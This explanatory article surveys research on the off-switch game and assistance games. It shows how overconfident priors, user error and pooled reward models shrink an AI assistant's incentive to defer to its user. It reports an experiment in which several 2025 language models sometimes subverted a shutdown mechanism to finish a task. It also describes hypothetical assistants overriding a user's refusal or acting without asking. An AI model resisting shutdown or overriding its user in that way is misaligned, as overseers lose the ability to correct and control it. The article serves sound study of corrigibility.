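# How overconfident priors about user preferences weaken an AI assistant's incentive to defer

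## What does it mean for an assistant to defer, and why does uncertainty lead it to?

An AI assistant defers when it proposes an action and leaves the decision to its user. Whether it has a reason to defer depends on what it believes about the user and how firmly. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that works on getting AI systems to do what people want, have studied this dependence since 2016 with small mathematical games in which an assistant tries to serve someone whose preferences it does not know. In these games, uncertainty about the user gives the assistant a reason to ask, or at least to let the user stop it. That reason weakens as the assistant becomes more certain, whether or not its evidence justifies that certainty.

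The standard example comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, whose *Human Compatible* (2019) describes a personal assistant that could book its user into an expensive hotel. The philosopher Sven Neth retells it in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025) with a user named Alice and an assistant named Rob. Rob does not know how much Alice would like the hotel at that price. It treats every net value to her between −40 and +60 as equally likely, with no booking counted as 0. The average is +10, so if Rob has to decide alone, it books the hotel, with a 40 percent risk of leaving Alice worse off.

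If Rob instead describes the plan and waits, Alice will refuse if the hotel has negative value to her and agree otherwise. Rob estimates a 60 percent chance that she agrees, with an average value of 30 when she does. If she refuses, she gets 0. The expected value of asking is therefore 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18, which is 8 more than booking outright.

Rob's *prior* is its probability distribution over what the user wants before it hears from Alice. Once Alice agrees, Rob can discard everything below zero, and the remaining distribution, from 0 to 60, is its *posterior*. Rob's beliefs have good *calibration* if the probabilities match what happens, so that about 60 percent of the users it thinks 60 percent likely to approve do approve. An *overconfident prior* is narrower than the real uncertainty about the user, though its average can still be right. If values for people like Alice run from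 −40 to +60 and Rob's prior runs only from 0 to 20, Rob has the right average but sees nothing to gain by asking, and it books a hotel that four in ten of these people would have refused.

### Deferring, seeking correction and accepting it

In the hotel case, deferring means showing Alice the plan and then doing what she decides. But Alice may be in a meeting, and asking her takes some of her attention. An assistant that invites a decision or correction despite such drawbacks is *correction-seeking*. Alice may also object without being asked, for example when the confirmation email arrives. An assistant that then changes both its belief about her and its behaviour is *accepting correction*.

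A system can do any one of these without the others. It could interrupt Alice constantly and ignore her answers. It could also book without asking her and cancel as soon as she complains, which is sometimes sensible. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) argues that an assistant built on a language model may do best to act on a request directly when the user can easily correct it afterwards. This reasoning doesn't apply to a non-refundable booking, because cancelling it wouldn't recover Alice's money.

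A robot can fail to accept correction even if it updates its beliefs by the rules of probability. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a case where a human and a robot take turns placing blocks, and the human has one of two shapes in mind. The robot interprets each of her moves as if she were building alone. If it initially assigns more than two-thirds probability to the wrong shape, no move of hers will stop it from building that shape. If she puts a block on the side, the robot completes the wrong shape by adding one on top, and if she puts hers on top, it adds one on the side.

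Much of the older literature is about accepting the most drastic form of correction, shutdown. As *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) recounts, Soares and colleagues asked in 2015 for a system that shuts down when somebody presses its shutdown button, and that neither prevents nor causes the press. Carey and Everitt added in 2023 that the system should keep a human informed enough to request shutdown when it would help. This comes closer to seeking correction, since a person who doesn't know what the system is about to do has little basis for objecting.

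### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models deferring as a game in which a robot moves once and a human moves at most once. The robot can take an action worth U to the human. The human knows U, but the robot has only a prior over it. The robot moves first and can act at once, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The original concern was a machine that could disable its own off switch, but the same game applies to Rob and Alice, with "switch off" meaning that Alice says no.

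| The assistant's move | Payoff if the user would block | Payoff if the user would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Propose and wait | 0 | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Both players receive the same payoff, so the robot has no interests apart from the human's. It can act against those interests only because it does not know U.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write Δ for the robot's incentive to defer: the expected value of proposing and waiting, minus the expected value of the best thing the robot could do alone. With π(U) for the probability that the human allows an action worth U to her,

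Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max{E[U], 0}.

Here E stands for an average taken over the robot's own beliefs. For the hotel, Δ = 18 − max{10, 0} = 8.

The paper's Theorem 1 concerns a rational user, who allows the action when U is at least zero and blocks it otherwise. With such a user, Δ is never negative, and it is strictly positive whenever the assistant gives some probability to the action being good for her and some to its being bad. This is because she blocks only what is bad for her. If she allows the action, the assistant does what it would have done anyway. If she blocks it, she avoids a loss, and so does the assistant, because it shares her losses.

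Let G be the probability-weighted gains in the prior (for the hotel, 0.6 × 30 = 18) and L the probability-weighted losses (0.4 × 20 = 8). Acting at once is worth G − L, while proposing is worth G because the user rejects any plan that would cause a loss. The incentive to defer, Δ, is the value of proposing minus the value of the assistant's best solo choice. If G is larger than L, the best solo choice is to act, so Δ = G − (G − L) = L. If L is larger, the best solo choice is to do nothing, which is worth 0, so Δ = G. Δ is therefore always the smaller of G and L. In the hotel case, Δ is 8, the expected harm that Alice's veto prevents. Russell also mentions the reverse case, a prior from −60 to +40, under which Rob alone would drop the idea. Δ is again 8, but here it is the expected value of the good bookings that Rob would have missed.

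The theorem holds however confident the assistant is, as long as it has some doubt. But the incentive to defer may be tiny. With Neth's prior, which ranges from −10 to +90, booking has an expected value of 40 and asking has an expected value of 40.5.

Uncertainty has this effect only if the user's answer depends on what the action is worth to her. If Alice decided by tossing a coin, proposing the hotel would be worth 5, and Rob would do better to book it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such a user to lightning, which can also switch a robot off but carries no information about whether the robot was doing harm. Real users fall somewhere between perfect judges and lightning, and their errors reduce Δ.

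The assistant also has to be able to learn something. An agent that will never get more evidence about its objective can replace its prior with the average and behave exactly as before. If nobody were there to ask, Rob could forget the range from −40 to +60, remember only the average of +10, and still act the same way. Once Rob can ask Alice, the average is no longer enough, because it leaves out the uncertainty that makes asking worthwhile. An assistant that keeps only its best guess about each user therefore loses its reason to ask.

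### Assistance games

The off-switch game is a small member of a larger family of games. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines a game in which a human and a robot act over time and receive the same reward. Only the human observes the parameter that fixes the reward, but both know the prior from which it is drawn. Researchers now call these *assistance games*, as Russell's essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* explains. The robot's best behaviour depends only on the current state of the world and the robot's current belief about the parameter, so it depends heavily on the prior with which that belief begins.

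The longer game gives the human a reason to teach. In one of Russell's examples, the user makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If she values a paperclip at 48 cents and a staple at 52, she would make two staples when working alone. In the game's solution, she gives up 4 cents to make one of each, because the robot will then infer that she values them almost equally and make 50 of each. That batch is worth $50 to her, while 90 staples would be worth $46.80. The robot doesn't learn her exact valuation, but it learns enough to choose the right batch.

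### Good's theorem and what the result assumes

Theorem 1 closely resembles an older result about evidence. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that someone who can make a free observation before choosing should expect to do at least as well by looking first. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out the proof and traces forerunners in Hosiasson's 1931 paper, Savage's 1954 book and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey. Without the observation, you choose the one act that is best on average across all the possible results. With it, you choose the best act for each result and then average, and an average of maxima cannot be smaller than the maximum of the averages. The expected gain, called the *value of information*, is strictly positive unless the same act is best whatever you see. For Rob, who books after a yes and doesn't book after a no, it is 8.

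Deferring is not quite the same as learning a fact, because somebody who learns a fact remains free to choose, whereas an assistant that defers hands the choice over. As Neth points out, Rob cannot defer, hear Alice refuse, and then book anyway. This makes no difference if Alice never errs, because Rob would want to follow her answer, but it matters when Rob suspects that her "no" might be a mistake.

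How well the result applies to real assistants depends on its assumptions. It assumes a rational user, who knows what the hotel is worth to her and answers accordingly. It also assumes that asking is free. Russell relaxes this by including a cost for the user's time, and the assistant then asks only if Δ exceeds that cost. At a cost of 10, Rob would book without asking even with its original, wide prior. The result also assumes that asking doesn't change the situation. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, illustrates how this can fail with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello, who has to keep a match dry, lights it to make sure that it is. An assistant's question could similarly change what Alice wants by the way it presents the hotel.

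The game lasts one round, and the user's decision is the robot's only evidence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might have reason to disable the switch, learn what it needs from those sources, and then decide for itself. When interaction is repeated, a question with little immediate value may be worth asking because it leads to a better one, as *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) notes. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) found efficient methods for repeated play that approach, in the long run, about 63 percent of the value of the best joint strategy. They also proved that guaranteeing a larger fraction is computationally intractable.

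The most important assumption here is that the prior is correct. In the basic game, the robot's belief is the distribution from which the user's U is drawn. Theorem 1's inequality holds without this assumption, since Δ is at least zero under any prior. But Δ is the assistant's own estimate of the value of asking, and when asking has drawbacks, the decision to ask depends on how large that estimate is. A company that sets the prior from market research can make the estimate badly wrong even if the assistant reasons correctly from that prior.

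Good's proof also assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs by the standard rule. Neth doubts that real AI systems will meet either condition exactly. *Corrigibility Transformation* raises the more basic objection that the off-switch result applies only to a system that is already trying to maximise the human's utility, and that building such a system is an open problem.

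### Language models

A large language model need not compute Δ. Neth concedes that nothing in the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, obviously corresponds to a rule like maximising expected utility. The game describes what a system trained to serve its users would gain from asking. Training that rewards serving users well should favour questions where Δ is large relative to the burden of asking, but whether it does is an empirical question.

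Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Value of Information* that many existing agents decide when to ask by using a confidence threshold that must be tuned by hand for each task. They instead had agents weigh the expected gain from a question against the effort it requires from the user. In tests on flight booking, online shopping, medical diagnosis and the game Twenty Questions, this method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives. The result suggests that weighing questions this way is useful to a language model, but it is no evidence that models do so unprompted.

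An assistant must also represent its uncertainty before it can act on it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves a version of the off-switch result for assistants that learn from a person's stated preferences. If the person is perfectly rational, the assistant always stays under supervision. If the person's rationality is limited, the assistant does so only if it explicitly models its uncertainty about the person's utility, which standard neural networks that output a single prediction do not do. The paper also describes an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which several 2025 language models, including GPT-5, sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most of the models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which holds the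 operator's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. The off-switch game could not have predicted this difference because it has no term for where an instruction appears.

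## How quickly does the incentive to defer shrink when the assistant is too sure?

If the user judges perfectly and asking has no downside, overconfidence shrinks the advantage of deferring but never makes deferring worse than acting alone. Once the advantage is small enough, though, a slight chance of user error or a slight downside to asking will make the assistant act alone. The advantage also shrinks faster than the prior narrows. If Rob's prior about the hotel becomes half as wide, Rob loses almost three-quarters of its incentive to ask.

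### Narrowing the hotel prior

Keep the average value of the hotel at +10, and let Rob's prior stretch a distance w to either side of it. In the original example w is 50, which gives the range from −40 to +60. Since acting alone means booking, Δ is the expected loss that Alice's veto would prevent. When w is more than 10, the part of the prior below zero has length w − 10. It carries a probability of (w − 10)/2w, and the average loss within it is (w − 10)/2. Multiplying the two gives

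Δ = (w − 10)² / 4w.

The incentive to defer is 8 at w = 50, 2.25 at w = 25 (where the prior runs from −15 to +35), and 0.083 at w = 12. It is zero when w is 10 or less, because Rob no longer believes the hotel could be bad for Alice.

Δ falls so fast because a narrower prior lowers both the probability Rob assigns to a refusal and the average loss that a refusal would spare Alice. When w drops from 50 to 25, the probability falls from 40 to 30 percent and the average loss falls from 20 to 7.5.

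These are all Rob's estimates. If the correct range is −40 to +60, asking is actually worth 8 more than booking, however narrow Rob's prior is. Alice loses that 8 only if overconfidence changes Rob's decision. At w = 12, Rob would underestimate the value of asking almost a hundredfold, but it would still ask as long as the question is free, and Alice would still get the full 18. With the earlier prior from 0 to 20, she loses the full 8 each time Rob books without asking.

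The direction of the effect doesn't depend on this prior being flat. With a perfect user, deferring is worth the average of max{U, 0}. Moving every value in a prior towards the mean by the same proportion either lowers that average or leaves it unchanged, and it doesn't change the value of the best solo choice.

### A wrong centre and a narrow spread

A prior can also be centred in the wrong place. Suppose Rob has the pessimistic prior from −60 to +40 when the truth is −40 to +60. Δ is still 8, so Rob asks, and Alice gets the same 18 as she would with the correct prior. If the misplaced prior is also narrow, from −20 to 0, Rob drops the idea without asking and Alice gets nothing. She loses 18 because the narrow prior is on the wrong side of zero, compared with the 8 she lost when it was centred correctly. A prior wide enough to reflect Rob's actual uncertainty therefore helps protect Alice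 when its centre is wrong.

An error in the prior's centre can raise or lower Δ. A prior from −50 to +50 is centred 10 too low and gives a Δ of 12.5, more than the correct 8. The prior from −10 to +90, which Neth uses, is as wide as Rob's original one, but its Δ is only 0.5 because so little of it lies below zero. A low Δ therefore doesn't prove that the prior is narrow. Δ depends on how much of the prior lies on the other side of zero from its centre, and how far that part extends from zero.

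### Bell-shaped priors

The flat prior has hard edges, and Δ hits zero exactly when the lower edge reaches zero. A Gaussian prior, the familiar bell curve, has no edges. With mean μ and standard deviation σ, and again a perfect user,

Δ = σφ(μ/σ) − |μ|Φ(−|μ|/σ),

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and Φ is the area under it to the left of that point. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plotted this relationship and found that Δ goes to zero as σ does, whatever the mean. For a plan with a mean value of 1, the figures are these:

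| Standard deviation σ | Chance the assistant gives to harm | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 0.40 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.083 |
| 1/2 | 2.3% | 0.004 |
| 1/3 | 0.13% | 0.0001 |

The first halving of σ divides Δ by about 5 and the second by about 20. If an assistant's prior has a standard deviation of 1/3 when it should be 1, the assistant underestimates the value of asking by a factor of roughly 650. Δ is still above zero, as Theorem 1 requires, but 0.0001 on a plan worth 1 is a negligible incentive. How narrow a prior has to be before the assistant stops asking depends on the loss from asking a question, which a later section works out.

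### Users who sometimes get it wrong

Real users sometimes block a good plan or wave a bad one through. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cover this case in their Theorem 2, which assumes a Gaussian prior but allows the user's probability of saying yes, π(U), to be almost any smooth function of what the plan is worth to her:

Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(C).

Here π′ is the slope of π, or how much an extra unit of value raises the chance that she says yes. The average slope, E[π′], measures how closely her answers follow her interests. C is a correction, where she overrides what the assistant would have done alone. If corrections came at random, each would lose |μ| of value on average, and the second term is that expected loss. The first term is the value gained because corrections are not random, and it has the assistant's uncertainty as a factor.

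The theorem agrees with two earlier cases. If Alice decides by tossing a coin, the slope of π is zero and the chance of a correction is one-half. With a mean of 10, Δ is −5, which matches the earlier comparison between 5 for proposing and 10 for booking. If the user is perfect, π jumps from 0 to 1 at U = 0, and its average slope is the height of the prior at that point, φ(μ/σ)/σ. Substituting this into the theorem gives the Gaussian formula above.

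The squared spread, σ², multiplies only the term in favour of deferring, so that term disappears as σ shrinks towards zero. The other term approaches |μ| times the chance that the user wrongly overrides a plan of value μ. If the user is fallible, a sufficiently narrow prior therefore makes the incentive to defer negative. In the limit, the same paper's Corollary 1 shows that an assistant certain of the user's preferences has a reason to avoid deferring unless the user is perfectly rational.

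The paper's main model of a fallible user is the "noisily rational" one, who rarely errs when much is at stake and often errs when little is. She says yes with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means more noise. For her, the point at which deferring stops paying has a simple exact form. Take a positive mean, so that the assistant would act if left alone, and compare two possible plans, one worth u to her and the other worth −u. Refusing the good one loses her as much as refusing the bad one saves. She is exp(u/β) times as likely to refuse the bad plan as the good one. But a Gaussian prior makes the good plan exp(2μu/σ²) times as likely to be the real one. Deferring pays when the first factor is larger than the second, that is, when

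β < σ²/2|μ|.

Halving the spread σ of the assistant's prior cuts the noise it will tolerate in the user's decisions to a quarter. With σ = 2, the assistant will consult a user who wrongly refuses a plan whose true value equals the prior mean of 1 up to 38 percent of the time. That limit falls to 12 percent at σ = 1, about 1 in 3,000 at σ = 1/2, and 1 in 65 million at σ = 1/3.

An assistant is sometimes right not to consult the user. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch. The car has good reason to believe it should drive safely to the school, and the toddler has little idea of what might be wrong. An overconfident assistant reaches the same conclusion about an adult who knows what she wants, because its prior is as narrow as the car's, even though it lacks good reason to be that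 certain.

### Misleading answers

In Neth's version of the hotel example, Rob has the prior from −10 to +90, and there is a small probability ε that the answer it hears is the opposite of what Alice prefers. Rob might mishear her over a bad line, or she might be lying to Rob or to herself. Neth calculates that if ε is above about 1.2 percent, Rob expects to do better by booking without asking.

The threshold is easy to derive for any prior. As before, let G be the probability-weighted gains and L the probability-weighted losses. Asking is now worth (1 − ε)G − εL, because Alice wrongly turns down a fraction ε of the gains and wrongly accepts a fraction ε of the losses. Booking outright is worth G − L. Asking is better as long as

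ε < L/(G + L).

In Neth's example, G is 40.5 and L is 0.5, so the limit is 0.5/41, or 1.2 percent. For Rob's original prior, from −40 to +60, the limit is 8/26, or about 31 percent, so Alice could answer wrongly almost a third of the time and still be worth asking. The limit falls to 15.5 percent at w = 25 and to 0.8 percent at w = 12, which is lower than in Neth's example.

Suppose Alice gives the wrong answer one time in twenty, whichever prior the assistant has. With nothing about Alice changed, an assistant with either of the two wider priors will ask her, but one with the narrowest will not. If the widest prior is correct, asking is worth 0.95 × 18 − 0.05 × 8 = 16.7, and the narrowest prior leaves her 6.7 worse off on an average booking.

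Even if Rob hears from Alice, it may not do as she says unless it has handed her the decision. Neth compares deferring with merely listening, for the prior from −10 to +90 and an error rate of 2 percent. Deferring is then worth slightly less than the 40 that Rob expects from booking at once, and listening is worth exactly 40, because Rob will book whatever she says. A refusal changes Rob's beliefs a lot, and it then thinks it about 84 percent likely that she really doesn't want the hotel. But it also thinks that she would lose only 5 on average if so, and would gain 45 on average if the refusal was a mistake. Booking therefore still has an expected value of nearly 3, so Rob books despite her refusal.

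Neth accepts that Rob is right to ignore a signal that is probably costing Alice money when Rob's prior is reasonable, but he objects to what happens when it isn't. The off-switch game was attractive because designers would not need to write down people's preferences correctly, since the assistant would defer anyway. But if answers can mislead, whether the assistant defers depends on its prior, and a correct prior is presumably as hard to write down as a correct set of preferences. Assuming that errors are rare doesn't help much, because for any error rate above zero, some prior is confident enough to make Rob book without asking. Neth also doubts that designers could just build assistants to assume that people never mislead, since an assistant with such a poor model of human psychology would do badly at many other tasks.

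A very wide prior can strengthen an assistant's incentive to defer but make the assistant less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a version of the game where the robot first gets a noisy estimate of a customer's preferences and then chooses a plan. The robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched that of a correct Bayesian calculation. More uncertainty raised Δ but lowered the value to customers, because the robot made too little use of what it already knew and proposed the wrong plans. The loss was greater when the robot had more plans to choose from.

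### Priors and errors of any shape

Real preferences may not follow a bell curve. Suppose that nine in ten users value the hotel at +15 and the tenth, who can't sleep near a busy road, values it at −35. The mean is +10, and Δ, the expected loss that a veto would prevent, is 0.1 × 35 = 3.5. A Gaussian prior with the same mean and standard deviation gives a Δ of only 2.3. An assistant can therefore have the right mean and standard deviation and still underestimate the value of asking by a third, because the bell curve misrepresents how the losses are distributed.

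Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, removed both assumptions. They allow any prior and any pattern of user error, and they prove that the assistant's best choice depends on just five numbers. These are the probability that the plan is good for the user, its average value if it is good, its average value if it is bad, and the probability that she decides correctly in each of the two cases. (The theorem as printed has the wrong probability in its loss term, but the proof has the right one.) Write r₊ for the chance that she allows a good plan and r₋ for the chance that she blocks a bad one. If the assistant would otherwise act, the result comes down to

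Δ = r₋L − (1 − r₊)G,

the harm that she prevents minus the good that she turns away.

Alice's two kinds of error have very different effects. If she approves every good plan but catches only half of the bad ones, Δ for the original hotel prior falls from 8 to 4. This kind of error can't push Δ below zero, because the worst she can do is approve everything, and then Rob does what it would have done anyway. If she instead blocks every bad plan but also some good ones, Rob will stop asking under the original prior once she refuses more than 44 percent of the good ones. With the narrowed prior at w = 12, Rob will stop once she refuses more than 0.8 percent. An overconfident assistant therefore has little incentive to defer to a cautious user who often says no, even though she may be the one with the most to lose from an unwanted booking.

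The analysis represents a user who makes mistakes as someone who, with some probability, tries to minimise her own utility. This is mathematically harmless, because there are only two answers and one must be worse, but Benavoli and colleagues find it unrealistic. They also object that the assistant in this model never learns the user's preferences, since its beliefs about her are given.

### Assistants that learn from stated preferences

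Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, therefore let the assistant learn about the user's preferences before it decides whether to defer. In their game, the user first sends a message listing choices she has made between pairs of options, such as two amounts of butter in a risotto. The assistant uses this list to estimate how much she values every option, including ones she has never compared. It can then replace her usual option with a new one, do nothing or defer to her. If two options are close in value, she may pick the wrong one, both in the list and when the assistant defers to her.

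The main result, already described from their later paper, is that an assistant defers to such a user only if it has some uncertainty about her preferences. Some uncertainty isn't enough, because whether deferring is best depends on how much uncertainty the assistant has relative to her error rate. An overconfident assistant can therefore have some uncertainty and still not defer. If messages carry a penalty, an assistant with no uncertainty never defers, even to a user who makes no mistakes.

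The paper supports this with 1,000 simulations. In each, the assistant received 30 noisy choices and had to decide what to do. The simulations compared four ways of inferring the user's preferences from those choices. An assistant that kept only the single most probable estimate of the preferences never deferred. The other three methods kept track of the remaining uncertainty, with different degrees of accuracy. Assistants using any of these three deferred some of the time, and their decisions differed little.

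The simulations suggest that even a rough account of uncertainty preserves much of the incentive to defer. This is encouraging for designers who can't calculate uncertainty exactly, but the result concerns errors in how the assistant processes its evidence, not errors in its prior. Benavoli and colleagues assume that both players know the correct prior. They acknowledge that this is unlikely to hold in practice and leave the effect of the choice of prior to future work.

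### When a well-calibrated assistant doesn't defer

So far the user has always known what the plan is worth to her, even if she sometimes answered wrongly. Often she doesn't know, because the assistant has seen something she hasn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues study this situation in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. They find that an assistant with exactly correct beliefs, working for a perfectly rational user, may still do best by acting without her.

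Their main example is about deleting files. The user's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The assistant writes code that is equally likely to suit the old version or the new one, and only the assistant knows which. Running the code has these payoffs:

| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| User has version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
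| User has version 2.0 | −1 (the code fails harmlessly) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user learns nothing about the code from being asked. On version 1.0 she expects −1 from running it and says no, and on version 2.0 she expects +2 and says yes. The average payoff is 1. The assistant and user do better if the assistant runs old-version code without asking and asks only about new-version code. The user can then infer that any code she is asked about is new-version, and she says yes only on version 2.0. The average payoff rises to 1.75, the highest any pair of strategies can achieve.

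The assistant in this example isn't too sure of anything. It skips the question when little can go wrong, so when it does ask, the user can infer that a crash is possible. Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant can always defer without loss if it knows nothing useful beyond what the user knows, as in the original off-switch game, or if it can tell her everything it has observed. Between these two cases, sharing more information can have counterintuitive effects. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, letting the user see her full version number rather than just the first digit raises the average payoff from 1 to 4/3, but the assistant asks less often. Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases arise outside constructed examples. Their game, like the original, has only one round and no penalty for asking.

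Not asking is good for the user in that game, but Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, describes a case where it harms her. A warehouse robot is about to grab an item from a high shelf, and its sensors show that a bracket will give way. It can go ahead or ask the operator, but it can't call off the grab by itself. The operator can't see the bracket. She thinks there is a 30 percent chance of a hazard, with a loss of 840, and a 70 percent chance of a safe grab, with a gain of 430, so she expects a net gain of 49. She would step in only if she put the chance of a hazard above about 34 percent. The robot can work out that she would let it proceed, so asking would carry a penalty of 100 and change nothing. It therefore goes ahead without asking, and the shelf collapses.

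A wider prior about what the operator wants would not have saved the shelf, because the robot already knew the grab would do harm. In Tong's model, the failure disappears if she understands that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, because she will then stop the grab when it asks.

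## How should data on many users be combined with evidence from one?

So far we have taken Rob's prior about the hotel as given. A real assistant has to base its prior on evidence, and before Alice has made any choices, the only evidence is about other people, such as surveys, purchase records and ratings of past answers. Once she starts choosing, the assistant also has evidence about her, though usually not much. How far that evidence should override the evidence about other people depends on how much people differ. If they differ a lot, a company can know the average user's taste precisely and still know very little about Alice's.

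### The hierarchical model

Statisticians combine the two with a *hierarchical model*, which describes variation at two levels. Users' preferences vary around a population mean μ with standard deviation τ, the *between-person spread*. Each user's reports vary around her true preference with standard deviation s, because people are sometimes careless or in an odd mood. The modeller estimates μ and τ from data on many users, then uses the population distribution as the prior for the next user's preference.

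If both kinds of variation follow bell curves, so does the posterior. After n reports that average ȳ, its mean is

(1 − B)ȳ + Bμ, where B = s² / (s² + nτ²),

and its standard deviation is τ√B. B is the *shrinkage factor*, the share of the weight that stays on the population mean. It is 1 before the user has reported anything and falls towards 0 as her reports accumulate. Her own evidence outweighs the population's once B is below one-half, which happens when n is greater than s²/τ². If the noise in her reports is as large as the between-person spread, her first report counts exactly as much as the population mean, and her second tips the balance. If the noise is twice as large, she needs more than four reports.

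*Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice Estimation* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) gives the formula for several preferences at once, such as a shopper's taste for each brand and her sensitivity to price, in which case B becomes a matrix. The formula is exact for numerical reports with bell-shaped noise and approximately right for choices. Liu and Zhang tested a hierarchical model on 98 shoppers' repeated choices among four brands of yogurt, holding back each shopper's last three purchases. A pooled model, which assumes that all shoppers have the same tastes, predicted 48 percent of those purchases correctly, and the hierarchical model predicted 75 percent. Its accuracy was 62 percent for shoppers with five to ten purchases on record and 95 percent for those with more than 40.

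When an assistant is estimating several preferences, evidence about one can also improve its estimate of another. Suppose that how much users value a quiet room and how much they value a late checkout have a correlation of 0.8. If Rob learns that Alice values quiet one standard deviation more than the average user, its estimate of how much she values late checkout should rise by 0.8 standard deviations, and the standard deviation of that estimate should fall to 60 percent of what it was. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) applies this idea to new users. Its method learns the correlations in advance from other people's complete preference profiles, then updates all its predictions about a new user after each answer she gives.

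### Mistaking the standard error for the spread

Suppose a company surveys 10,000 users, measures each one's preference accurately, and finds that the value of some action to them averages 1, with a standard deviation of 2 between people. A new user then gives three reports averaging −2, each with noise of standard deviation 2. The weight on the population average, B, is 4/(4 + 3 × 4), or one-quarter, so the assistant should estimate the action's value to her as 0.75 × (−2) + 0.25 × 1 = −1.25, which means she probably doesn't want it.

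The company also knows how precisely it has measured the average. The *standard error of the mean* is 2/√10,000 = 0.02, which describes uncertainty about the average, not about any one person. The most common error in building a prior is to use this figure as the prior's spread. B is then 0.9997, and the same three reports move the estimate by less than a thousandth, to 0.999.

Under this prior, her reports would outweigh the population mean only after she had given more than 4/0.0004 = 10,000 of them, which is the number of people surveyed. Surveying more people would make each of her reports change the assistant's estimate less, so if the company had surveyed a million people, she would need more than a million reports.

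The mistake also removes the assistant's reason to ask her. With the right prior, the chance of harm is 31 percent and Δ is 0.40, as in the earlier table of bell-shaped priors. With a spread of 0.02, zero lies 50 standard deviations below the mean. The assistant then assigns harm a probability with more than 500 zeros after the decimal point, so Δ is effectively zero.

The correct variance for a new user is the between-person variance plus the squared standard error, here 4 + 0.0004. Surveying more people shrinks only the second term, which matters when the survey is tiny. With four respondents, for example, the standard error is 1, so the prior's standard deviation should be 2.24 instead of 2.

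A company can make a related mistake without calculating a standard error, by attributing all the variation in people's answers to noise. This in effect sets τ to zero. If the company asks each person only once, and the answers are as noisy as this user's, they will have a variance of τ² + s² = 8. These answers alone don't show how much of that variance comes from real differences between people and how much from noise. To separate the two, the company needs repeated answers from at least some of the same people.

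### What pooled reward models hide

The usual way of training assistants on human preferences makes this assumption. Annotators compare pairs of answers, and a *reward model* learns to give each answer a score that predicts which one they will prefer. Developers then train the assistant to produce answers with high scores, a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The standard formula for the predictions is the Bradley–Terry model:

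P(a preferred to b) = exp(u(a)) / (exp(u(a)) + exp(u(b))).

An annotator has a 50 percent chance of choosing either of two options with equal scores, and a 73 percent chance of choosing an option that leads by 1. The score u is the same for everybody, so the model can represent disagreement between annotators only as noise, as though one typical person kept changing her mind.

Suppose that half of users value an action at +5 and half at −5, compared with doing nothing. In the pooled data the action wins half of its comparisons with doing nothing, so the reward model gives the two the same score. If the assistant asks first, half of users get 5 and the other half get 0, so asking is worth 2.5 more on average than acting or doing nothing. The scores would also be equal if every user were indifferent to the action, and asking would then gain nothing. The assistant therefore cannot tell from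 the scores whether asking is worthwhile.

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) considers a question on which 51 percent of people prefer one answer and 49 percent the other. A system that can't tell users apart can either always give the majority's answer, which leaves 49 percent of people unhappy every time, or give each answer in proportion to its support, which leaves everyone unhappy about half the time. The paper shows that choosing after learning who the user is can never do worse on average than choosing before, by the same inequality as in Good's theorem.

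Pooling can also get the ranking wrong. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a person's judgment but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator is. In their example, a company trains a college-admissions assistant on feedback from its customers, most of whom have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The assistant learns to leave the grant out. Suppose, for illustration, that four in five users value the information at −1 and the fifth values it at +20. Including it is worth 3.2 on average, yet its pooled score is about 1.4 lower than the score for leaving it out. Asking each user, and including the information only for those who want it, would be worth 4 on average.

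Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by their *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores an option by how often it beats the others. This ranking matches the ranking by average value if users' disagreement follows the same pattern for every answer. But no method that uses only anonymous comparisons can always recover the ranking by average value, even with unlimited data.

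Their partial remedy is to learn a distribution of scores for each answer. Anonymous data can reveal a spread because an action that divides users wins a different share of comparisons from one that leaves everyone indifferent. An action worth +5 to half of users and −5 to the rest would win half its comparisons against something everyone values at +2, and also half against something everyone values at −2. An action worth 0 to everyone would mostly lose to the first and beat the second. The learned spread doesn't vanish as data accumulates, so it resembles the spread between people rather than the standard error.

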